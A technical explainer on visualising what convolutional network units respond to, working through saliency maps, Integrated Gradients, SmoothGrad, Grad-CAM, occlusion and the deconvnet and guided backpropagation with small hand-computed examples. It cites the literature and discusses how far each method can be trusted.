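# Seeing what the units of a convolutional network respond to: gradient methods, up-convolutional reconstruction and how far each can be trusted

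## Units, receptive fields and the three questions a picture can answer

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes in an image and returns a set of numbers, usually one score for each category on a fixed list. The image passes through a series of layers, and each layer applies small grids of numerical weights to the output of the layer below. A training procedure sets these weights by adjusting them over many labelled images until the scores are mostly right. Such networks date from around 1990 and spread through image recognition after 2012, when one of them reached an error rate of 16.4% on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, against 26.1% for the runner-up, according to Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013).

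Each score at the end of the network has a meaning by design because it belongs to a category, but the numbers in between have no assigned meaning. AlexNet, the 2012 network, has about 650,000 units and 60 million weights, according to *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (2018), a survey by Qin, Yu and colleagues. No unit comes with a description of what it responds to, so visualisation methods try to supply one as a picture. Gradient methods use calculus to work out how a unit's value changes as the pixels of an image change. Up-convolutional reconstruction trains a second network to turn the first network's internal numbers back into an image.

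### One layer on a small image

Our example is a 4 × 4 pixel greyscale image, with 0 for black and 1 for white. It shows a white stripe, two pixels wide, that stops one row short of the bottom. Next to it is a filter, a 3 × 3 grid of weights.

```
image            filter
0  1  1  0       -1  0  1
0  1  1  0       -1  0  1
0  1  1  0       -1  0  1
0  0  0  0
```

Convolution lays the filter over a 3 × 3 patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the nine products. The filter fits into this image in four positions, so convolution gives four numbers. They are large and positive at the left edge of the stripe, where black changes to white, and negative at the right edge, where white changes to black. A rectifier (ReLU, for "rectified linear unit") then replaces each number x with max(x, 0), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Finally,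 max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each small window, here 2 × 2.

```
convolution      rectifier      max-pooling
 3  -3            3  0           3
 2  -2            2  0
```

A feature map is the grid of numbers that one filter produces as it moves across the image. In the example, every number after the image itself is the activation of a unit. Because one filter produces the whole map with the same weights, researchers often treat the map as a single detector, call that a "unit" too, and ask what it responds to anywhere in the image. Papers also use "neuron", "feature", "filter" or "channel" for much the same thing.

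Real layers differ mainly in size. Zeiler and Fergus's network takes a crop of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each and applies 96 filters of 7 × 7, which move two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). Pooling then leaves 96 feature maps of 55 × 55. A filter higher up has a separate grid of weights for each feature map below it and adds up the results. In the last few layers, which are fully connected, every unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer below. A final step, the softmax, turns the class scores into probabilities.

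### Receptive fields

A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its activation. The theoretical receptive field depends only on the sizes of the network's filters and pooling windows and the steps in which they move. A unit in the small feature map above has a field of 3 × 3 pixels. On a larger image, a second 3 × 3 filter stacked on the first takes in nine neighbouring units, whose overlapping 3 × 3 patches together cover 5 × 5 pixels. A third such filter widens the field to 7 × 7. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a similar example with two 2 × 2 filters, which together cover 3 × 3 pixels.

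A filter of width k widens a unit's receptive field by (k − 1) × j pixels, where j is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the filter's input map. Strides and pooling increase j, so fields grow faster in the upper layers. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the 7 × 7 filters move in steps of two pixels, so j is 2 and 3 × 3 pooling widens the field to 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels. The pooling also moves in steps of two, which raises j to 4, so a further 3 × 3 filter would add eight pixels. In *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), Hadji and Wildes link this growth to the shift from edges in the lower layers to object parts and whole objects in the upper ones.

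The theoretical field is only an upper bound on the size of the pattern a unit can detect, and *Size Matters* (2021) uses it that way. Pixels near the centre of the field affect the unit much more than those near the edge. With two stacked 3 × 3 filters, the central pixel feeds into all nine intermediate units, whereas a corner pixel feeds into one. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that in deep networks, influence falls off from the centre roughly along a bell curve, so the area with a noticeable effect takes up a fraction of the theoretical field. That area can start small with common random initial weights, and it grows during training.

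The term "effective receptive field" has two meanings. In that paper it means the smaller area with real influence, but Le (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, uses it for the whole area that can have any influence. "Empirical receptive field" is a safer term for the part that has measurable influence.

### The gradient of an activation

The gradient of an activation with respect to the pixels is a list with one entry per pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which the activation changes as that pixel changes and the others stay put. For the pooled value of 3 in the example the list is easy to write down. The 3 came from the top-left position of the filter, where it equals the sum of three pixels in the third column minus the sum of three pixels in the first:

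```
-1  0  1  0
-1  0  1  0
-1  0  1  0
 0  0  0  0
```

This is the filter itself, placed where the maximum occurred. The three white pixels in the second column have a gradient of zero, and three black pixels have a gradient of −1, because the gradient measures how sensitive the activation is to a pixel, which is not directly related to the pixel's brightness. The gradient also depends on the image. If the image is turned upside down, the maximum comes from the bottom-left position and the whole pattern moves down a row. On a uniformly grey image all four sums are zero, so the rectifier outputs zero and the gradient is, by the usual convention, zero everywhere, even though the unit has not changed.

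In a deep network, backpropagation computes this gradient by starting at the chosen unit and applying the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Training uses the same procedure to compute gradients with respect to the weights, so people often confuse the two. A convolution multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, so the derivative with respect to either one is the other. In the example, the gradient with respect to the nine weights would be the top-left patch of the image.

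Training changes a network's weights w to reduce an error C, in steps of w ← w − η ∂C/∂w, where η is a small step size and the images stay fixed. Visualisation keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient of an activation a with respect to the image x. Some methods display this gradient for a given image, and others use it to change the image, in steps of x ← x + η ∂a/∂x. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made both kinds of picture from a trained network.

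### Three questions

A picture of a unit or a layer can answer any of three questions: which region of a given image activates the unit, what pattern activates the unit most, independent of any particular image, and what a layer retains about an image.

For the striped image, each question has a different answer. The top three pixels of the first and third columns drive the pooled unit. The unit responds most strongly to any 3 × 3 patch with a black left column and a white right column, in any of the four positions. The middle column is irrelevant, so a great many images drive the unit equally well and no single one is *the* preferred image.

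The layer retains only what can be inferred from the four rectified numbers (3, 0, 2, 0). If pixels lie between 0 and 1, the 3 fixes six of them exactly. Given those, the 2 implies that the first and third pixels in the bottom row are equal. The zeros imply only that the second column is in total at least as bright as the fourth, both over the top three rows and over the bottom three.

The answers can also differ. The four numbers still reflect that the stripe stops short of the bottom, since a full stripe would have given a second 3 in place of the 2, but the pooled unit has the value 3 either way. A perfectly accurate picture of what this layer retains would therefore show a detail that makes no difference to the pooled unit above it, and would mislead anyone who took it as evidence about that unit.

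The literature also distinguishes these questions. Simonyan and colleagues separate a saliency map, which is specific to one image, from an artificial image that shows what a class unit responds to independently of any particular input. Zeiler and Fergus take an approach somewhere between the two, showing each feature map's nine strongest responses across a set of photographs. In one case the nine patches seem to have little in common, but the visualisations highlight the grass in the background. Because they cover only nine particular regions, concluding that "this unit responds to grass" is an inference, though a reasonable one.

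Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, ask which information a layer's features preserve and which they discard. The reduction in the number of values alone makes some loss likely. Zeiler and Fergus's network takes in an image as 150,528 values, and its top convolutional layer outputs 9,216.

Some classifications group together methods that answer different questions. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) sorts methods by goal and algorithm into three classes. One covers methods that alter the input and observe the effect, for instance by moving a grey square across the image. Another covers methods that pass contributions backwards through the network. The third, "input reconstruction", includes both the search for a unit's preferred image and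 the recovery of an image from a layer. The table in this report sorts methods by question instead. Its third column refers to image priors, which are assumptions about what images look like.

| Family of methods | Question | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which region of this image drives the unit? | The network, one image, one unit | The size of the gradient at each pixel |
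| Deconvnet and guided backpropagation | Which region of this image drives the unit? | The network, one image, one unit, a changed rule for the backward pass | A picture of the structures in the image that contribute to the activation |
| Activation maximisation | What pattern does the unit prefer in general? | The network, one unit, a starting image, usually a hand-written image prior | An artificial image with a high activation |
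| Search through a learned generator | What pattern does the unit prefer in general? | The network, one unit, a second network trained to produce realistic images | A more realistic artificial image with a high activation |
| Layer inversion by gradient | What does the layer retain? | The network, a layer's activations for one image, a hand-written image prior | An image with nearly the same activations |
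| Up-convolutional reconstruction | What does the layer retain? | A layer's activations, a second network trained on pairs of activations and images | An estimate of the average image that gives those activations |

"Gradient method" is a loose label for some of the methods in this table. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which introduced guided backpropagation, states that neither that method nor the deconvnet computes a true gradient.

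### Two meanings of "deconvolution"

In mathematics, deconvolution is the inverse of convolution: it recovers the input from the output. Visualisation papers mostly use the word for something weaker, transposed convolution. This multiplies each number in a feature map by the filter's weights, writes the results back onto the patch that the number came from, and adds them up where patches overlap. With the rectified map of the example it gives:

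```
-3  0  3  0
-5  0  5  0
-5  0  5  0
-2  0  2  0
```

The result is the same size as the original image but does not reproduce it. For example, the white second column is missing. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, advise against the word "deconvolution" for this reason. They also note that a transposed convolution amounts to the gradient of some convolution with respect to its input, which is why backpropagation uses the same arithmetic.

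Two different tools are named after this operation. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet sends an activation backwards through the transposed filters of the network under study, and involves no training. Its name comes from deconvolutional networks, which Zeiler and others proposed in 2011 as a way of learning features without labels. An up-convolutional network learns its filters. In Dosovitskiy and Brox's version, each layer first enlarges a feature map by replacing every value with a 2 × 2 block that has the value in one corner and zeros elsewhere. It then convolves the result with weights learned from photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox note that such layers are often called "deconvolutional" and warn readers not to confuse their approach with the deconvnet.

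The term "deconvolution" is ambiguous. The survey *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) groups visualisation, image segmentation and the sharpening of low-resolution images under it, and Grün and colleagues call every backward-pass method "deconvolutional", including the ordinary gradient. Calling the untrained backward pass a "deconvnet" and the trained one an "up-convolutional network" removes the ambiguity.

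The difference affects how far each picture can be trusted. A deconvnet picture depends on the network under study and one image, while an up-convolutional picture also depends on the photographs used to train the second network and on how well that training went. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, accordingly rate gradient methods as more trustworthy, which is the usual view. But they count the deconvnet, saliency maps and layer inversion all as gradient methods, and only layer inversion answers the same question as an up-convolutional network. The remaining questions are why gradient methods are trusted more and whether their pictures deserve that trust.

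## Using the gradient to find the image regions that drive a unit

The saliency map, the simplest gradient-based visualization, shows how sensitive a unit's activation is to each pixel in a given image. Its mathematical guarantee is exact but covers only very small changes to the image. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM are designed to produce more useful visualizations from gradients, but each adds an assumption.

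### From the gradient to a saliency map

If a unit's activation were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular image it behaves much like one. Simonyan and colleagues build on this with the first-order Taylor approximation:

```
a(x + d) ≈ a(x) + g · d
```

Here x is the image, d is a small change to it with one number per pixel, and g is the gradient at x. The product g · d multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient entry and adds the results. The gradient therefore acts as the weights, and a small change to a pixel with a large entry changes the activation a lot.

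Producing the map for one unit and one image takes five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and store every activation.
2. Start a backward pass with a 1 at the chosen unit and a 0 at every other unit in its layer.
3. Apply the chain rule layer by layer, down to the pixels. In training, backpropagation stops just short of the pixels because training never changes them, as Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari point out in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021).
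4. Discard the signs. A colour image has three gradient entries per pixel, for red, green and blue, and the map keeps the one that is largest in size. Entries of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 become 0.5.
5. Display the resulting numbers as brightness.

The whole procedure needs a single backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues also average the maps from ten cropped and mirrored copies of the image.

The same gradient can produce quite different pictures depending on how it is displayed. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reports that discarding the gradient's signs gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs, possibly because an object can be lighter or darker than its background. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the paper's data, the positive entries alone indicate support for a class. A few pixels also have far larger gradients than the rest, so a map can look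 almost entirely black unless the display caps the top 1% of values.

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where entrants had to draw boxes around objects. They built a colour model of the object from the most salient 5% of pixels and one of the background from the least salient 30%, then used a segmentation algorithm to separate the two. The resulting boxes were wrong for 46.4% of test images, with five guesses allowed per image. The winning entry's error was 29.9%, but it was trained on object positions, while Simonyan and colleagues' network was trained only on category labels.

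That is a good result for a network that was never trained to locate objects. However, the score reflects the colour segmentation as well as the gradient. They added that step because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. The contest also measured whether a map locates the object, which may not be all that drives the unit if the network relies partly on the background.

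### A three-pixel network

A network small enough to work out by hand shows what the gradient contains. It has three pixels with values (2, 1, 0), three intermediate units and one unit of interest, a:

```
h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2) = ReLU(3)  = 3
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x3)   = ReLU(1)  = 1
h3 = ReLU(x3 − x1)   = ReLU(−2) = 0
a  = h1 − h2 + h3    = 2
```

The backward pass starts at a, which rises by 1 for each unit of h1, falls by 1 for each unit of h2 and rises by 1 for each unit of h3. The rectifiers in h1 and h2 have positive inputs, so they let the signal through unchanged. The input to h3 is −2, and a small change to the pixels would leave its output at zero, so nothing passes through it. Adding up the remaining routes gives the gradient:

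```
       via h1   via h2   via h3   gradient
x1        2        0        0        2
x2       −1       −1        0       −2
x3        0        1        0        1
```

The entry for x3 is positive because raising x3 lowers h2, which counts against a. Raising one pixel at a time by 0.1 confirms all three entries:

```
pixels          h1    h2    h3    a     change
(2.1, 1, 0)     3.2   1     0     2.2    0.2
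(2, 1.1, 0)     2.9   1.1   0     1.8   −0.2
(2, 1, 0.1)     3     0.9   0     2.1    0.1
```

Raising all three pixels by 0.1 changes a by 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.1, as the formula predicts. The saliency map drops the signs, giving (2, 2, 1). It shows the first two pixels as equally bright, although brightening the first raises the activation and brightening the second lowers it.

### What the gradient guarantees

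By definition, the gradient gives the exact rate of change at the image itself. In networks built from weighted sums, rectifiers and max-pooling, the formula a(x) + g · d is also exact until the change d switches a rectifier on or off, or changes which number is the largest in a pooling window.

Past that point, the prediction can fail. In the three-pixel network, h2 reaches zero once x3 has risen to 1. Raising x3 by 1.5 should bring a to 3.5 according to the gradient, but the true value is 3.

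A saliency map reliably shows how tiny changes to one image would affect a unit, but people usually want to know the effect of large changes, such as removing an object. Like the black pixels of the striped image, x3 adds nothing to any of the sums but still has a nonzero gradient.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-pixel example of how misleading sensitivity can be. The unit computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), or equivalently min(1, x). As x increases from 0 to 2, the activation rises until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the saliency map is blank, although this pixel alone raised the activation. The unit is saturated, meaning that its input is far enough above 1 that a small change in either direction does not affect the activation.

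Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the image x with a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black one. It takes the gradient at many points on the straight line between the two and averages:

```
IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂a/∂x_i on the line from x′ to x
```

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is the full rise in the activation. In general, the values for all pixels add up to a(x) − a(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and a user can check the sum on every image.

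Completeness fixes the total, but the baseline determines how the method divides it among the pixels. For the three-pixel network with a black baseline of (0, 0, 0), the gradient is (2, −2, 1) along the whole line, so the pixels receive (4, −2, 0). With a uniformly bright baseline of (2, 2, 2), the gradient is the same but the pixels' distances from the baseline change, so they receive (0, 2, −2). The first pixel goes from most important to irrelevant, and the second changes sign. Both results are correct for their own baseline, and nothing in the network determines whether to compare the image with a black one or a bright one.

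A black baseline also keeps black pixels from showing up in the map, because their distance from the baseline is zero. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem for methods that multiply the gradient by the image. If a classifier recognises a black ball on a white background, the map will never highlight the ball.

The straight line from the baseline to the input is also a choice, and another path can divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line x1 is always smaller, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics changes one input at a time and averages over every order, which gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

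They argue for the straight line on the grounds that two inputs should receive equal credit if they play interchangeable roles and have equal values in both the image and the baseline. Among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always ensures this. They argued from such principles because they could not think of an experiment that separated the errors of an attribution method from the errors of the network or the side effects of altering the image. The principles rule out some bad methods, but they do not establish that the images along the line, which for a black baseline are dimmed copies of the original, are good evidence about the original.

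### Noise and SmoothGrad

Saliency maps of photographs look speckled. In Smilkov and colleagues' map for a photograph of a gazelle, the bright pixels are scattered across the picture and match the animal only roughly. Either the network depends on scattered pixels or the gradient is a poor measure of what it depends on.

Smilkov and colleagues suspect that the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. They gradually changed a photograph into a copy with random noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient entries for a single pixel varied widely, even compared with the largest entry in the whole gradient.

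For example, suppose that as a pixel gets brighter, an activation rises with a slope of 2 for the first hundredth of the brightness range, stays flat for the next hundredth, then rises with a slope of 2 again, and so on. The average slope over any visible change is 1, but the gradient at any one point is either 2 or 0, depending on the pixel's exact brightness. Thousands of such pixels would spoil the map with a random pattern of bright and dark dots.

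SmoothGrad averages the fluctuations away. It makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a map for every copy and takes the mean:

```
smoothed map = (1/n) × sum of the maps at x + noise
```

Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. The noise worked best with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values, although the ideal level varied from image to image.

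If SmoothGrad averages signed gradients and drops the signs only at the end, the average is, apart from sampling error, the exact gradient of a blurred version of the unit, whose activation is the unit's average activation over noisy copies of the image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, says this makes the maps clearer but the local information slightly less precise. Using the map to explain the real unit also assumes that the blurred unit is a fair stand-in for it. If the network does use fine detail, SmoothGrad removes that as well.

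The evidence for SmoothGrad is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen images and judged its maps more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, meaning that the highlights stayed on the object. They had no correct maps to compare with. Judging maps by eye favours those that match what a person expects, so it would count against an accurate map of a network that relies on the background. They call their explanation of the noise a conjecture and add that the smoothing might work for other reasons, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses much the same recipe with about 50 copies and 5–20% noise, still calls it uncertain whether the speckle comes from the network or from the method.

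SmoothGrad does little about saturation. In the min(1, x) example, noise of 10% of the range from 0 to 2 has a standard deviation of 0.2. The noise would have to lower the pixel by more than five standard deviations, from 2 to below 1, for a noisy copy to have a nonzero gradient. Smilkov and colleagues therefore also tried smoothing Integrated Gradients. This produced more coherent maps than Integrated Gradients alone, but it relies on the assumptions of both methods.

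### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids speckle by stopping the backward pass long before it reaches the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it mainly for class scores, but it works for any activation that depends smoothly enough on the layer below. The name is short for "gradient-weighted class activation mapping". The steps are:

1. Choose a unit, such as a class score before the softmax, and a convolutional layer below it, usually the last one.
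2. Compute the gradient of the unit with respect to every number in that layer's feature maps.
3. For each feature map, average the gradient over all positions. This gives one weight per map, positive if the map tends to raise the unit's activation.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the maps together.
5. Replace negative numbers with zero, to keep only the positions that count in favour of the unit.
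6. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between neighbouring positions smoothly.

Selvaraju and colleagues prefer the last convolutional layer because its units respond to complex patterns such as object parts, and its maps still have a spatial layout. In the networks they used, those maps have 14 × 14 positions, so each position corresponds to a 16 × 16 pixel square in an image 224 pixels wide. Grad-CAM can therefore show a region but no detail within it.

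Grad-CAM separates classes well. In a picture of a cat and a dog, its map for each class covers the correct animal, whereas guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for both. Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps from both methods with the effect of masking patches of the image, using 2,510 photographs. The average rank correlation with masking was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would mean that the regions were ranked in the same order and 0 would mean no relation. Grad-CAM therefore agrees only weakly with masking, which directly measures what changes the score.

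One cause of error is the averaging in step 3, according to Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. A small example shows how. Take a single 2 × 2 feature map, and let a class score be the sum of its four numbers, each times its own weight:

```
feature map    weights     Grad-CAM    position by position
 2  2           3  −1       2  2        6  −2
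 0  0           1   1       0  0        0   0
```

The score is 6 − 2 = 4. The gradient at each position is the weight there, and the four weights average to 1, so Grad-CAM returns the feature map unchanged. It highlights the top right as strongly as the top left, although the top right lowered the score by 2.

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each number by its own gradient, as in the last grid. They prove that when the last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM applied to that convolutional layer breaks the score down exactly, apart from a constant. In the many networks that average each feature map before the final layer, the gradient is the same at every position in a map, so averaging the gradients loses nothing and both methods give the same result.

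The proof and the example do not cover step 6, because they concern positions in the feature map, not in the image. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both rely on the two corresponding, so that the top-left number in the feature map describes the top-left part of the image. Draelos and Carin consider the enlargement acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. These networks do preserve the layout, but a unit near the top of a deep network can have a receptive field that covers most of the image, and it need not depend mainly on the pixels at the corresponding position.

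### Do positions in the feature map match positions in the image?

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested this assumption. They took one position in a 7 × 7 feature map and changed the image in small steps along the gradient to bring all the activations at that position down to zero. They took the pixels that changed most over 500 steps to be the ones the position depends on. They then blurred the pixel changes into a map and compared it with the square region of the image beneath the chosen position.

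The match was poor for ResNet101, a network with about a hundred layers, and a photograph of a bear. Some positions depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, and others on areas that extended across the body and into the background. In a shallower face-recognition network, positions mostly depended on the area beneath them, but in deeper ones the top row of the feature map depended on the middle of the face.

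Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarged feature maps are unreliable for deep networks. Their example images show that the assumption can fail, which is enough to reject it as a general rule, but they report no figure for how often or how far the regions shift. Their test also finds the pixels that can most easily silence a position, which are not necessarily the ones that activated it. In the three-pixel network, for instance, brightening the second pixel would be one of the quickest ways to lower a, but that pixel was already lowering a.

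Zhang and Günther also used the procedure to explain class scores and compared it with Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs. Removing the 10% of pixels that their method ranked highest damaged the network's performance more than removing Grad-CAM's top 10% (scores of 0.43 and 0.27). When they removed half of the pixels, removing those ranked highest by Grad-CAM did slightly more damage (2.26 against 2.17). So Grad-CAM's broad regions contain much of what the network uses, but Grad-CAM is worse at identifying the most important pixels. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM had nearly identical scores throughout, which fits the algebra for networks that average their feature maps.

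### Locating regions by covering them up

Another way to locate a region, which needs no gradient, is to cover parts of the image and record how the unit responds. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used this approach in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* to find empirical receptive fields. They studied two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained to recognise objects in ImageNet and the other to recognise scenes in the Places collection.

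For each unit, Zhou and colleagues searched 200,000 images for those that activated it most. They made about 5,000 copies of each one, covering a different spot in each copy with a random patch of 11 × 11 pixels. The spots lay on a grid with steps of three pixels. A large change in activation meant that the covered spot mattered, so the copies gave a map of the important spots in each image. They then centred each map on the position where the unit had responded and averaged the maps to get the unit's receptive field.

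The table lists the layers from lowest to highest, with the width of the fields in pixels and the spread between units. "Pool" and "conv" stand for pooling and convolutional layers.

| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured, Places network | Measured, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
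| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

In the lowest layer, the measured width is nearly the same as the theoretical one. In pool5 it is a little over a third of the theoretical width, or about 14% of the area. The two networks agree closely despite their different training, so the shrinkage seems to come mainly from their design. The measured widths also vary more between units of the same layer in higher layers, which can't be calculated from filter sizes.

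These measurements also matter for Grad-CAM. When a 6 × 6 pool5 map is enlarged to the width of the image, each position covers a square just under 40 pixels wide, but the measured fields are almost twice that width. Even in this fairly shallow network, a unit therefore depends on considerably more of the image than its own square, though on much less than its theoretical field. The measurements are weaker evidence about the sideways shifts that Zhang and Günther describe, because averaging over many images would blur any shift that varies with a unit's position in the map.

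Zhang and Zhu call this an accurate way to compute receptive fields. Covering a patch is a large change, so it can reveal a saturated input that the gradient misses. In the min(1, x) example, setting x to 0 lowers the activation from 1 to 0, although the gradient is 0. But the result depends on the size and content of the patch. An 11-pixel patch cannot resolve details much smaller than 11 pixels, and Zhang and Günther point out that black squares or noise create sharp edges, which a network may treat as features of some class.

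Covering one spot at a time can also miss inputs that substitute for each other. If a unit takes the larger of two numbers and both are 1, covering either one leaves the activation at 1, so both score zero. Max-pooling creates this situation whenever a pattern appears twice in the same window.

For the three-pixel network, the methods give these answers to the question of which pixels drive the unit:

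| Measurement | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, bright baseline | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Fall in activation when the pixel is set to 0 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Every row is computed correctly from the same network and image. The rows differ because each measures the effect of a different change: slightly altering one pixel, gradually changing a dark or bright image into the original, or removing one pixel while keeping the others.

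## Changed backward rules: the deconvnet and guided backpropagation

SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM remove the speckle of saliency maps by averaging gradients. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation instead produce clean, detailed pictures by changing what the backward pass does at each rectifier. The result is no longer a derivative, so it isn't guaranteed to show how small changes to the image affect the unit. Later work found that these pictures depend mostly on the image and the lower layers, and only weakly on the unit being examined.

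### The deconvnet procedure

Zeiler and Fergus's procedure combines a search through photographs with a backward pass:

1. Run a large set of photographs through the network and find the feature map's nine strongest activations.
2. For each one, run its photograph through the network again and record which position held the largest number in every max-pooling window. Zeiler and Fergus call these records "switches".
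3. Keep the chosen activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
4. Unpool: put each number back at the position recorded in the switch, with zeros in the rest of the window.
5. Rectify the result. The network's own feature maps are never negative after a rectifier, so Zeiler and Fergus require the same of the reconstructed ones.
6. Apply the transposed filters, which gives a reconstruction of the layer below.
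7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 down to the pixels.

In the striped-image example, the pooled unit has the value 3 and its switch points to the top-left position. Unpooling puts the 3 there, rectifying changes nothing, and the transposed filter gives:

```
-3  0  3  0
-3  0  3  0
-3  0  3  0
 0  0  0  0
```

With a single layer, no negative signal reaches a rectifier during the backward pass, so the deconvnet's result is the gradient multiplied by the unit's activation, and the two images differ only in overall brightness. They can differ in other ways once there are several layers.

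### What Zeiler and Fergus concluded

The pictures suggested that the layers of Zeiler and Fergus's network form a hierarchy. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh patterns and text. Layer 4 responded to parts typical of certain classes, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varying poses. Pictures from different stages of training suggested that the lower layers settle within a few passes through the training images, while the upper ones take 40 to 50.

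Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve a network. They traced artefacts in AlexNet's second-layer pictures to the first layer's large stride, and found that the first-layer filters covered few medium-sized details. So they reduced the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. The artefacts disappeared and classification improved, which is good evidence that the pictures had revealed a real fault. But the fault was in a low layer, where the pictures are easiest to interpret.

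As a check, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across three test photographs and recorded the total activation of the strongest feature map in layer 5. The activation fell sharply when the square covered the region that the deconvnet picture showed. They took this to validate their other pictures too. The check confirms the location in those cases, but it doesn't test the detail inside the region, such as the exaggerated eyes and noses in their pictures of dogs.

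Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) used the deconvnet to compare whole networks. In *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, they sent all of a layer's activations back through a deconvnet, in both AlexNet and VGG-16, a deeper network with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. They concluded that VGG-16 discards irrelevant background better. For a photograph labelled "mousetrap", the picture from the last layer kept the mouse's head, which they attributed to mice and mousetraps often appearing together. This explanation assumes that the picture shows evidence for the class, which later tests cast doubt on.

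### Three rules for a rectifier

Convolutions and max-pooling pass signals backwards in the same way in the deconvnet and in ordinary backpropagation. The difference lies in the rectifier. Let y be the number that entered a rectifier on the forward pass, R the signal that arrives from above on the backward pass, and T the signal that the rectifier passes down:

```
true gradient            T = R  if y > 0              otherwise 0
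deconvnet                T = R  if R > 0              otherwise 0
guided backpropagation   T = R  if y > 0 and R > 0    otherwise 0
```

The true gradient blocks the signal wherever the rectifier was off. The deconvnet instead blocks negative signals, whether or not the rectifier was on. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal in both cases. The rationale is that negative signals come from units that lower the activation being visualized, so removing them leaves only the structures that support that activation.

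In the three-pixel network, the inputs to the three rectifiers are 3, 1 and −2, and the signals arriving from the unit a are 1, −1 and 1. The three rules give:

| Rule | Signal passed at h1, h2, h3 | Result for x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 1, −1, 0 | 2, −2, 1 |
| Deconvnet | 1, 0, 1 | 1, −1, 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1, 0, 0 | 2, −1, 0 |

Only the first row is the derivative. Guided backpropagation gives the third pixel a value of 0, although its true rate is 1, because it removes the route through h2. The deconvnet gives the third pixel the correct value of 1, but only by coincidence, because its signal travels through h3, which is off. The same route reduces the first pixel's entry from 2 to 1.

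Deleting the negative signals can also hide the difference between two units. Suppose a second unit, b, computes h1 − 2·h2 + h3. Its true gradient is (2, −3, 2), so the third pixel matters twice as much to b as to a. Guided backpropagation gives (2, −1, 0), the same picture as for a, because the size of h2's weight has no effect as long as the weight is negative.

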